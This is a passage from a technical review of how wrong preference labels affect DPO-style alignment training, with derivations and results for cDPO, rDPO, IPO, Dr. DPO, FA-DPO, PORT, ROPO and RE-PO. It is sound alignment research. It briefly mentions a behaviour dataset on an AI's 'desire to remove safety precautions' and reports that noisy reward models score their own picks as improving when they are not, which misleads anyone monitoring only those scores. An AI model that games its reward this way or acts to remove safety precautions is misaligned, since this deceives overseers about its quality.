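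Im and Li looked for that shape by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs with DPO, IPO and SLiC, on Anthropic datasets of statements that do or don't express a given behaviour. Flip rates ranged from 0% to 50%, with ten runs per setting. The two cluster centres were 18.3 units apart for one behaviour, willingness to make acausal trades (deals between parties that cannot communicate), and 5.1 units apart for the other, a desire to remove safety precautions.

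Accuracy on the first behaviour stayed high until a much higher flip rate, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%. The pattern was the same for all three losses and for labels from uncertain annotators. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the clusters further and tolerated more noise, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them less and tolerated less noise.

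This evidence is narrow because the tests covered only two behaviours and used responses of at most six tokens. They measured whether the model ranks two given responses correctly, not whether it can write a good one.

### Why some studies find tolerance and others damage

Many of the reassuring results measure accuracy on pairs of responses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models kept their accuracy until 30% to 40% of labels were reversed. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips mostly shrink the gap between the scores. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both accuracy and the score gap on HH-RLHF. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered an 86-million-parameter reward model's accuracy by 0.9 points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels reversed. Its average score gap, however, halved at 16%. A 2-billion-parameter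 model's average gap halved at 33%.

Errors in the test labels hide some of the damage. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, a true drop of 10 points shows up as only 5.

A smaller score gap isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer can compensate with a smaller $\beta$. It can even help. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipping 30% of the labels made a reward model trained on UltraFeedback less overconfident and halved its calibration error. But in a test by Wu that doesn't depend on the size of the gap, flipped labels also damaged the ranking of responses. For each of 200 prompts, a noisy reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses, and the reward model trained without flips scored the choice. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. The noisy models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number of candidates, so anyone monitoring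 only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

Much of the quality a policy loses to flipped labels may come from slower training. Near the start of training, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ reduces the average push from 0.5 to $0.5 - \varepsilon$, so two passes with 20% flips should move the policy about as far as 1.2 passes without flips. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, DPO without flips reached a win rate of 37.8% after one pass and 50.0% after two. Linear interpolation gives 40.2% for 1.2 passes, and the actual result after two passes with 20% flips was 41.7%. With 10% flips, two passes should equal about 1.6 without flips, which gives an estimate of 45.1%; the actual result was 45.9%. This rough calculation holds only while margins are small, but it fits the finding that a second pass helped at every flip rate.

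Longer training can make up for lost progress only up to a point. When Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia-2.8B through one epoch of DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but then win rate fell while accuracy and test loss kept improving. This can happen because, as *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains, DPO can improve the order of two recorded responses while moving probability to worse responses outside the dataset. Long training may also partly explain why *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found less tolerance for noise in reward models. After five epochs with half the labels arbitrary, average accuracy on RewardBench was 75.7%, compared with 84.3% without added noise. If the labels were two-way, making half of them arbitrary would reverse about a quarter of them.

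The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs, the reward models stayed largely intact, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed their signal. This is surprising because wrong labels on clear pairs get the largest weights. Wu explains that close pairs supply most of what a reward model learns. Gao and colleagues found that different kinds of noise did similar damage, which is compatible with Wu's result. Their noise made the labels on close pairs nearly random, whereas Wu reversed every one of them, which trains the model to consistently prefer the wrong response.

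Random flips can also produce a systematic bias in the reward model. As Wu raised the flip rate from 0% to 50%, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. At 50%, the labels carried no information about which response was better, and the reward model ranked responses partly by length.

In simulations, Luo and colleagues separated errors in the strength of a learned preference from errors in its direction, meaning the relative importance of different features. When labels were flipped at random and features were normally distributed, DPO underestimated the preference's strength, but its estimate was not biased in any direction. They then gave the features a skewed distribution and concentrated the flips on comparisons with a high value of a feature unrelated to quality. The estimated direction was off by 9 degrees when all labels were correct, 16 degrees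 when 10% were flipped, and 58 degrees when 40% were flipped. At 40%, none of the noise-correcting methods they tried recovered the true direction.

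## Loss functions that correct for wrong labels

If a developer knows that random flips reversed, say, 20% of the labels, a different loss function can remove the average effect of the flips without identifying which labels are wrong.

Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. Under the policy's implied preferences and random flips, a recorded label has probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$$

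Minimising the negative logarithm of this expression is ordinary maximum likelihood. FA-DPO, described below, does this with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair. The earliest correction used a simpler approximation.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It moves the logarithm inside the sum:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

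The log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so this loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. It is also known as label smoothing, which means training treats each label as 80% likely to be right instead of certain.

Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the cDPO loss equals $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$, which is the DPO loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. The gradient weight becomes $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $m = \log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. At larger margins the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin.

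If the egg pair's only label is wrong, DPO keeps pushing the policy towards the four-minute answer, while cDPO stops once the margin reaches 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, that margin still lets the odds of the wrong answer grow by a factor of about a million.

On average, cDPO's smoothing with rate $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time, so it doesn't undo the flips it was meant to correct for. Flips reduced the 90% preference for the ten-minute answer to 74%, and smoothing reduces it further to 64%. The best margin was 2.20 without flips and 1.05 with them, and cDPO lowers it to 0.59. cDPO therefore limits how far a policy can go in memorising a wrong label, but it also weakens the correct preferences further.

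### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result. They call the method robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\text{loss} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average over the flips, this equals the DPO loss on the original labels. Let $u$ be the margin in favour of the response the annotator actually chose. The recorded margin is $u$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-u$ with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

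$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(u) - \varepsilon\ell(-u)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-u) - \varepsilon\ell(u)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

$$= \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(u) = \ell(u)$$

The terms in $\ell(-u)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that $\varepsilon$ is the true flip rate and is the same for every pair. If the estimated rate is wrong, some bias remains.

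The identity used for cDPO turns the rDPO loss into $\ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$. Where cDPO charges for the margin, rDPO pays for it, and its gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the three losses weight a pair like this:

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
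| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 |

rDPO adds the same 0.33 to the weight of every pair, whether its label is right or wrong, so wrong labels also get more weight than they do in DPO. Since 80% of the labels are right, the additions produce a net push of $0.33 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.2$ towards the annotators' original choices, which exactly replaces the push lost to the flipped labels.

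This works on average, but a training run reuses the same single label for each pair. The rDPO weight falls from 1.33 at very negative margins towards 0.33 at large positive ones and never reaches zero, so the loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum. Even with many labels per pair, the best margin is finite only if the preferred response's recorded share of votes stays below $1-\varepsilon$. At a margin of 5, rDPO's weight is about 50 times DPO's. If a model has enough capacity to fit pairs one by one, DPO's margins grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, while rDPO's grow in proportion to the number of steps, including on wrongly labelled pairs.

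Long training on finite data is therefore riskier with rDPO than with DPO, and the training loss doesn't reveal the problem because it keeps improving. A developer needs held-out pairs to decide when to stop. Their labels don't have to be clean. Random flips shrink every checkpoint's lead over 50% accuracy by the same factor, so with enough pairs the best checkpoint still scores highest. The stopping point matters less with cDPO because the cap limits how far training pushes each pair.

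The choice of loss makes almost no difference if training stops very early. When all margins are zero, each of the three losses weights all pairs equally, so the first updates have the same direction and differ only in size.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the variance of the rDPO loss, which gives another reason to keep margins small. In terms of the margin $u$, the standard deviation of the loss on one pair is $|u|\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.67 times the size of the margin when 20% of labels are flipped and 2.4 times when 40% are.

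### The error bound for rDPO

The theory covers how fast rDPO approaches the right policy as data accumulates. Its cleanest form is for log-linear policies, where $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. Training only the last layer of a language model is the usual picture. With $n$ pairs, the error in the learned weights is, with high probability,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right)$$

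The shortfall in average reward is of the same order. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed, the bound scales as $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, so it is five times larger at 40% flips than with none. Plain DPO has no comparable guarantee on flipped data, because adding more labels can't move its best margin for the egg pair from 1.05 back to 2.20.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Besides a known, uniform flip rate below one half, it requires that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the ideal policy is in the log-linear class, and that features and weights are bounded. The reference model's responses must also vary in every direction of the feature space, since otherwise some weights would have no effect on the data. For neural networks whose features change during training, part of the bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

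The constant $\gamma$, the smallest slope of $\sigma$ at any margin the policies can reach, can also make the bound very large. If margins can reach 10, $\gamma$ is about 1/22,000 and the bound is about 22,000 times larger than the simple rate. The useful part of the bound is how the error scales with the flip rate.

### Tests on film reviews and HH-RLHF

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO in a setting where its assumptions hold. GPT-2-large completed IMDb film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels at random and trained on 10,000 pairs.

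After 1,000 steps, or 1.6 passes over the data, DPO without flipped labels had an average reward of 0.99. With flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. Part of DPO's shortfall came from training too long, since its reward had been 0.93 after 200 steps, when it had seen just under a third of the data. In a version with a separate reward model and PPO, the ordinary loss gave 0.78, the conservative loss 0.87 and the robust loss 0.94. Compared with the ordinary loss, the conservative loss, which smooths the labels, thus lowered reward when it trained the policy directly but raised it when it trained a reward model.

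The second test used HH-RLHF with its original labels, whose flip rate nobody knows. Of the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, rDPO did best with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on part of the test set, and cDPO then used the same value. The figures below are percentage improvements in win rate over the starting model, measured against the dataset's chosen responses:

| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
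| GPT-2-large | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The best value of $\varepsilon$ is well below the 25% that relabelling suggested for this dataset. This is consistent with many disputed labels being on close pairs, where correcting for flips is inappropriate. But $\varepsilon$ is also a tuned hyperparameter here, so its best value is a poor estimate of the true flip rate.

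At zero margin and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights of cDPO, DPO and rDPO are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.625, and the win rates follow the same order, so some of the gain could come from larger steps. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient, which would weaken this explanation. A comparison with separately tuned learning rates would settle the question.

### IPO's squared loss

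The shape of the loss can also limit the margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO to stop overfitting, without modelling flipped labels. They point out that if people prefer one response 80% of the time, a handful of labels may well be unanimous. DPO's optimum then gives the other response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. They suggest that RLHF with a reward model suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the infinite score gap that unanimous labels imply.

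IPO minimises $(m - \tfrac12)^2$, so the optimal margin for a pair with unanimous labels is one half. If the reference model finds two responses equally probable and every label favours the first, IPO's optimum gives that response a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's optimum gives it 100% at both values of $\beta$.

IPO's best margin is linear in the share of votes, so random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply every margin by $1-2\varepsilon$, whether the preference is close or clear. The margin is $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities, so multiplying $\beta$ by $1-2\varepsilon$ restores the policy that IPO would have learned without flips. A developer who tunes $\beta$ on held-out pairs can make this correction without knowing $\varepsilon$ and without extra computation.

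The argument holds at the optimum and with plenty of data. During training, IPO's weight is proportional to $1 - 2m$, which grows without limit as $m$ falls. A label that contradicts the policy at $m = -2$ has five times the weight it had at the start, whereas DPO's weight can at most double. The original experiments use toy problems with three or four possible responses and don't test any of this on language models.

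Later results for IPO are mixed. In the film review test, IPO ended at 0.82, below DPO. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on HH-RLHF. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 61.5% for IPO and 58.5% for DPO. Without added flips, however, IPO's win rate was 50.8%, compared with 54.4% for DPO.

### Distributionally robust DPO

Wu and colleagues ran that comparison to test their own method, Dr. DPO, which needs no flip rate. It reweights pairs by how well the current policy agrees with their labels:

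$$\text{loss} = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

The expectation is taken over the pairs, in practice over a batch. The loss multiplies each pair's usual DPO gradient by the ratio of $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ to its average. A small $\beta'$ greatly reduces the weight of suspicious pairs, which are those with high loss, and a large $\beta'$ makes the method approach ordinary DPO. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the multipliers are about 2.0 and 0.0 at $\beta' = 0.1$, and about 1.4 and 0.6 at the default of $\beta' = 1$.

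Dr. DPO's name is a little misleading. Distributionally robust optimisation normally trains a model for the worst reweighting of its data, which would put more weight on high-loss pairs, many of which have wrong labels. Dr. DPO instead uses the most favourable reweighting, the one under which the labels are most probable. The similarly named methods in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) address a different problem, in which users' preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the training data.

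At $\beta' = 1$, the combined weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for $m$ and $-m$, so correct and wrong labels get equal weight when the policy's preference is equally strong. If the policy favours the better answer by 2 on every pair and 20% of labels are wrong, the wrong labels supply 65% of the total weight under DPO but 20% under Dr. DPO. Lowering $\beta'$ to 0.5 reduces their share under Dr. DPO to 3%.

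At the default setting, minimising the loss means maximising the average of $\sigma(m)$, and random flips change that average from $A$ to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)A$. The same policy maximises both for any flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, so the method needs no estimate of $\varepsilon$. However, the loss ignores how strong a preference is. If 51% of annotators favour one response, the average still rises as the margin grows without limit, just as it does for a 90% preference. Disagreement among careful annotators keeps the margin small under DPO, but under this loss it only affects which response is preferred.

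The method takes one extra line of code and almost no computing time. In the HH-RLHF test, with Pythia-2.8B and random flips, accuracy on the dataset's own test labels was:

| Loss | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads throughout, but its accuracy still drops by 7 points, nearly as much as DPO's 8. It also leads with no added flips, so part of its advantage may be unrelated to flips, although Wu and colleagues attribute that lead to noise already in the data. Lowering $\beta$ in plain DPO didn't make up for flipped labels in their film review tests.

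The win rates, judged by GPT-4, are harder to believe. When 40% of the labels were flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Flipping labels should not improve a model's writing, so Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead at that noise level probably overstates its benefit.

Discounting can also start too soon, because a low $\sigma(m)$ early in training may only mean that the policy has not yet learned the preference. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, analyse a related form of down-weighting under random flips and find that near the start it removes more good signal than noise. In their analysis, the down-weighting begins to help once the average of $\sigma(-m)$ over correctly labelled pairs falls below $\varepsilon$. For 20% flips and equal margins, that happens at a margin of 1.39, which is also where wrong labels begin to outweigh correct ones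 in DPO.

### A flip rate for each pair

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) is the loss that Xu and colleagues built on their model of a separate flip rate for each pair. It puts that rate, $\varepsilon_x$, into the exact likelihood:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Chowdhury and colleagues rejected the uniform version of this loss as biased, and Xu and colleagues later proved that it is consistent. Both claims are correct, because the loss has a different average value from the DPO loss on the original labels, but the preference probabilities that minimise it are still the true ones if the flip rates are correct.

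The gradient weight is the DPO weight multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x}$$

With $\varepsilon_x = 0.2$, FA-DPO gives a label that contradicts the policy a weight of 0.23 at $m = -2$ and 0.02 at $m = -5$, while DPO gives it 0.88 and 0.99. A pair with a flip rate of 50% has no influence on training. Above 50% the gradient reverses, so training treats the rejected response as the better one. FA-DPO can therefore learn the correct preference from a wrong label, which none of the uniform corrections can do.

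Training estimates the flip rates, so nobody has to supply them. It alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip model, the logistic regression that predicts the rates. The flip model's features come from calculations that DPO already needs, so it adds little computation. The order of training matters. In a test with 20% flips, accuracy was between 97% and 99% when the flip model started training before the policy and between 77% and 85% when it did not.

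Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on flips that depend on content. They drew a random logistic model over the pair's features, reversed every label whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the model to reach a chosen total. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, accuracy on clean test pairs was:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
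| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

The uniform corrections fail because the flips are concentrated in certain kinds of pairs. When nearly all the labels for one kind are wrong, there are too few correct labels to outweigh them, and rDPO's extra push toward the given labels strengthens the error. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO ended below chance.

The results for FA-DPO probably overstate how well it would work in practice. A fixed rule reversed labels based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO's flip model can use, so the reversals were predictable. Real annotators are unlikely to err so regularly. The team gave the flip model only the length features to make the test harder, but these were evidently enough. On HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart, FA-DPO kept 98.8% accuracy with 40% of labels reversed. The results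 without added flips are closer to practice. There, FA-DPO's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was practically the same (66.9% against 67.0%).

The theory is also partly circular. The policy converges to the right preferences if the flip model is correct, and the flip model converges if the policy is correct, but neither is correct when training begins. To get started, the method relies on the fact that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.

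### Weighting single tokens

All the losses so far treat a response as a unit, although a good answer can contain a false sentence and a bad one can contain useful steps. PORT gives each token position its own weight. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch and compares the two responses position by position. Where the rejected response's token ranks higher than the chosen one's, the position gets less weight:

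$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

$F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the $t$-th tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are tuned constants. PORT needs no flip rate, reward model or second backward pass, but the ranks are unreliable if a batch holds only one pair. PORT is derived from a formula that also includes each pair's flip rate and gradient size. It uses the ranks in place of both, but their correlation with the quantity they replace was only 0.45.

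Zhu and colleagues compared methods on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, after flipping 30% of its labels, and repeated each run with three seeds. On Llama-2-7B, PORT's win rate was 67.6% and DPO's was 56.8%. On Qwen3-4B, PORT's was 53.6% and DPO's was 46.3%, and a method that selects training samples did as well as PORT.

The gain probably doesn't come from suppressing bad tokens. The experiments used $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, which puts every weight between 1.11 and 2.02. Every token therefore counted for more than in ordinary DPO, and the typical effect was similar to making $\beta$ about 1.5 times as large. Running ordinary DPO with that larger $\beta$ would show how much the token weights contribute. Matching tokens by position is also crude, because the tenth word of one answer is usually unrelated to the tenth word of the other.

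### Systematic error

The chemistry paragraph from the egg example raises the four-minute answer's score by three points, so only 31% of annotators prefer the ten-minute answer. Suppose a developer mistakes this for ordinary noise and sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$. With many labels for the pair, the following margins in favour of the ten-minute answer minimise each loss. The true margin is 2.20 under DPO and 0.40 under IPO, which uses a different scale.

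| Loss | 20% random flips | Three-point bonus |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | −0.80 |
| cDPO | 0.59 | −0.46 |
| rDPO | 2.20 | −1.49 |
| IPO | 0.24 | −0.19 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | no upper limit | no lower limit |

When most annotators prefer the worse response, no loss restores the right order. rDPO assumes that flipped labels have weakened the majority's preference, so it strengthens that preference and makes the annotators' mistake worse. The more cautious losses do less damage in this case because they make smaller corrections, which is also why they recover less under random flips.

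Dr. DPO also downweights correct labels when the same kind of error occurs throughout the dataset. Once the policy has learned to favour confident explanations, a correct label for a plain answer has a low $\sigma(m)$, and the loss treats it as a flipped label.

FA-DPO's per-pair flip rate doesn't remedy a bias towards longer answers, because its features don't record which response is longer. Suppose annotators always choose the longer answer when the lengths differ greatly, but the longer one is better only half the time. The correct flip rate for such pairs is 50%, which would remove their influence on training. But a policy that prefers long answers predicts all of these labels, while a 50% flip rate gives each label a probability of one half. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the biased policy.

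A method can't distinguish a shared bias from a genuine preference using the labels alone. It needs something more, such as a restriction on what the policy can learn or evidence from another source. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to reproduce the score differences of an explicit reward model. This did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. It can help only to the extent that the reward model, or the extra caution in the method's pessimistic version, resists the bias.

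ROPO combines a robust loss with filtering and belongs with the methods that look for suspect pairs. The table gives the change in win rate compared with DPO, in percentage points, for the losses covered here. The random-flip figures come from Zhu and colleagues, who used Llama-2-7B and flipped 30% of labels. The figures for content-dependent flips come from Xu and colleagues, who used Llama-3.1-8B and flipped 40%.

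| Method | What it needs or assumes | Main weakness | Random flips | Content-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | A rough flip rate | Shrinks correct preferences further | +3.7 | 0.0 |
| rDPO | The true flip rate, equal for all pairs | Margins keep growing in long training | +5.3 | −0.2 |
| IPO | A well-tuned $\beta$ | No ceiling on the pull of wrong labels | +0.6 | – |
| Dr. DPO | A policy that is already mostly right | Ignores the strength of preferences | +4.8 | – |
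| FA-DPO | Features that predict flips | Flip model and policy depend on each other | – | +12.4 |
| PORT | Token ranks that reveal noise | Gain may come from a larger effective $\beta$ | +10.8 | – |

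## Finding, removing and relabelling suspect comparisons

A noise-correcting loss keeps every pair but changes how much each one affects training. Developers can also identify labels that are probably wrong, then drop, reverse or replace those pairs. The methods below all re-examine one fixed dataset. Because its wrong labels aren't known, the methods need a substitute for the truth, usually the policy itself or a group of other models.

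### ROPO

ROPO uses the policy. Liang and colleagues alternate between training with a noise-tolerant loss and discarding the pairs with the highest loss, then build new pairs for the prompts that lost theirs. The loss adds a second term to DPO's $\ell(m)$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

On its own, the $\sigma(-m)$ term is equivalent to Dr. DPO at its default setting, so random flips don't change its optimum. With $\alpha = 14$, the value in the main experiments, ROPO gives a pair a gradient weight of 1.00 at a margin of zero, 0.59 at −2 and 0.27 at −5, whereas the weight under DPO rises towards one as the margin falls. The DPO term is meant to preserve some of the strength of each preference, but it preserves little. If 60% of annotators favour one answer, the best margin under DPO corresponds to a 60% preference, and the best margin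 under ROPO to an 88% preference.

Partway through training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to finding wrong labels. With 30% flips and pairs on which 60% of people agree, DPO's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimum to guarantee that a wrong label has a higher loss than a correct one. ROPO's $\sigma(-m)$ term gives the same guarantee as long as the policy orders each pair correctly. However, both losses fall as the margin $m$ rises, so for any given policy they rank the pairs identically. ROPO's advantage must come from the policy used for the ranking, which has memorised fewer wrong labels.

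In a test with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR summaries, 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO loss. The other 40% had not been flipped, though some of their labels were probably wrong to begin with. If 20% of all labels were flipped, removing a fifth of the pairs with the same accuracy as ROPO would lower the flipped share of the remaining pairs to 10%, but would also discard unflipped pairs amounting to 8% of the dataset.

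Dropping pairs also loses prompts, some of them important. For each dropped prompt, the policy generates several new responses. ROPO pairs each of them with both original responses, always labels the original as better, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This crude rule can mislabel pairs. If the policy has learned to give the ten-minute egg answer, ROPO may label that answer worse than the old four-minute one. Choosing the lowest loss makes this less likely, but it also favours pairs that match what the policy has already learned.

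The table shows GPT-4-judged win rates against an older OpenAI model on UltraFeedback and Alpaca, and against the dataset's preferred summary on TL;DR.

| Data and model | DPO, no added flips | 20% | 40% | ROPO, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
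| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| TL;DR, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

When 40% of the labels are flipped, ROPO loses at most 3.4 points, while DPO loses up to 21.6. ROPO also leads by 16 to 22 points on TL;DR without any added flips, which Liang and colleagues attribute to noise already in the data. Another possible explanation is that the replacement pairs train the policy to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, and the test compares the policy's summaries with the dataset's.

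In Liang and colleagues' breakdown for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, ROPO's new loss adds 3.7 points to DPO's win rate, filtering adds another 1.7, and the replacement pairs subtract 0.4. These results don't support their claim that filtering is the most effective part of ROPO. The conference version, *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), adds four more realistic kinds of noise and again reports that the method outperforms every baseline.

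### Estimating reliability during training

RE-PO removes nothing. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that this person's recorded label matches the true preference. For every pair in a batch, the method calculates how likely the label is to be correct:

$$w = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(m)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

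It then trains on $w\,\ell(m) + (1-w)\,\ell(-m)$ and moves $\eta_k$ slightly towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels. This is expectation-maximisation, which Dawid and Skene applied to unreliable observers in 1979.

Cao and colleagues write that for a wrong label, $w$ approaches zero and the update turns towards the true preference. In their algorithm, the update doesn't reverse direction as long as $\eta_k$ is above one half, because the gradient weight, $w - \sigma(m)$, is then always positive. At $\eta_k = 0.9$, a label that contradicts the policy has a weight of 0.43 at a margin of −2 and 0.05 at −5, so it still moves the policy towards the recorded preference, but only weakly. When RE-PO uses the DPO loss, its policy updates are the same as FA-DPO's, except that the flip rate depends on who gave the label and not on the text.

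Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO) on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, though simple label smoothing did better in two of them. The 7-point gain, for DPO on Mistral, depended on starting all reliabilities at 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points.

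Those datasets don't record who labelled what, so RE-PO could only estimate one flip rate for all labels. MultiPref is a better test of RE-PO because it identifies its 227 annotators. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate there from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3.

An independent comparison is less favourable. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained three models on UltraFeedback without added flips and measured win rates against plain DPO, which would score 50%. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the results were:

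| Model | Dr. DPO | ROPO | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 51.1 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 63.3 |

RE-PO did worse than plain DPO on six of the seven benchmarks with the 7B model. Cao and colleagues had started from models with full instruction tuning, and they warn that RE-PO might fail with a badly misaligned starting model. The choice of starting model may explain part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why the smaller Qwen did better than the larger one.

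Cho and colleagues proposed PLC-DPO, which treats each label as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied. For ties, such as pairs of equally bad responses, it pushes the margin between the two responses towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO because early margins provide little information about the labels.

### Votes by other models

Other models can do the checking instead. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* scored pairs with reward models trained on the dataset under inspection. Yeh and colleagues later had a committee of public reward models vote on each label. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods, including versions of both. They cleaned four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on each result with DPO, and scored its responses with a reward model that had no part in the cleaning. The average scores were:

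| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
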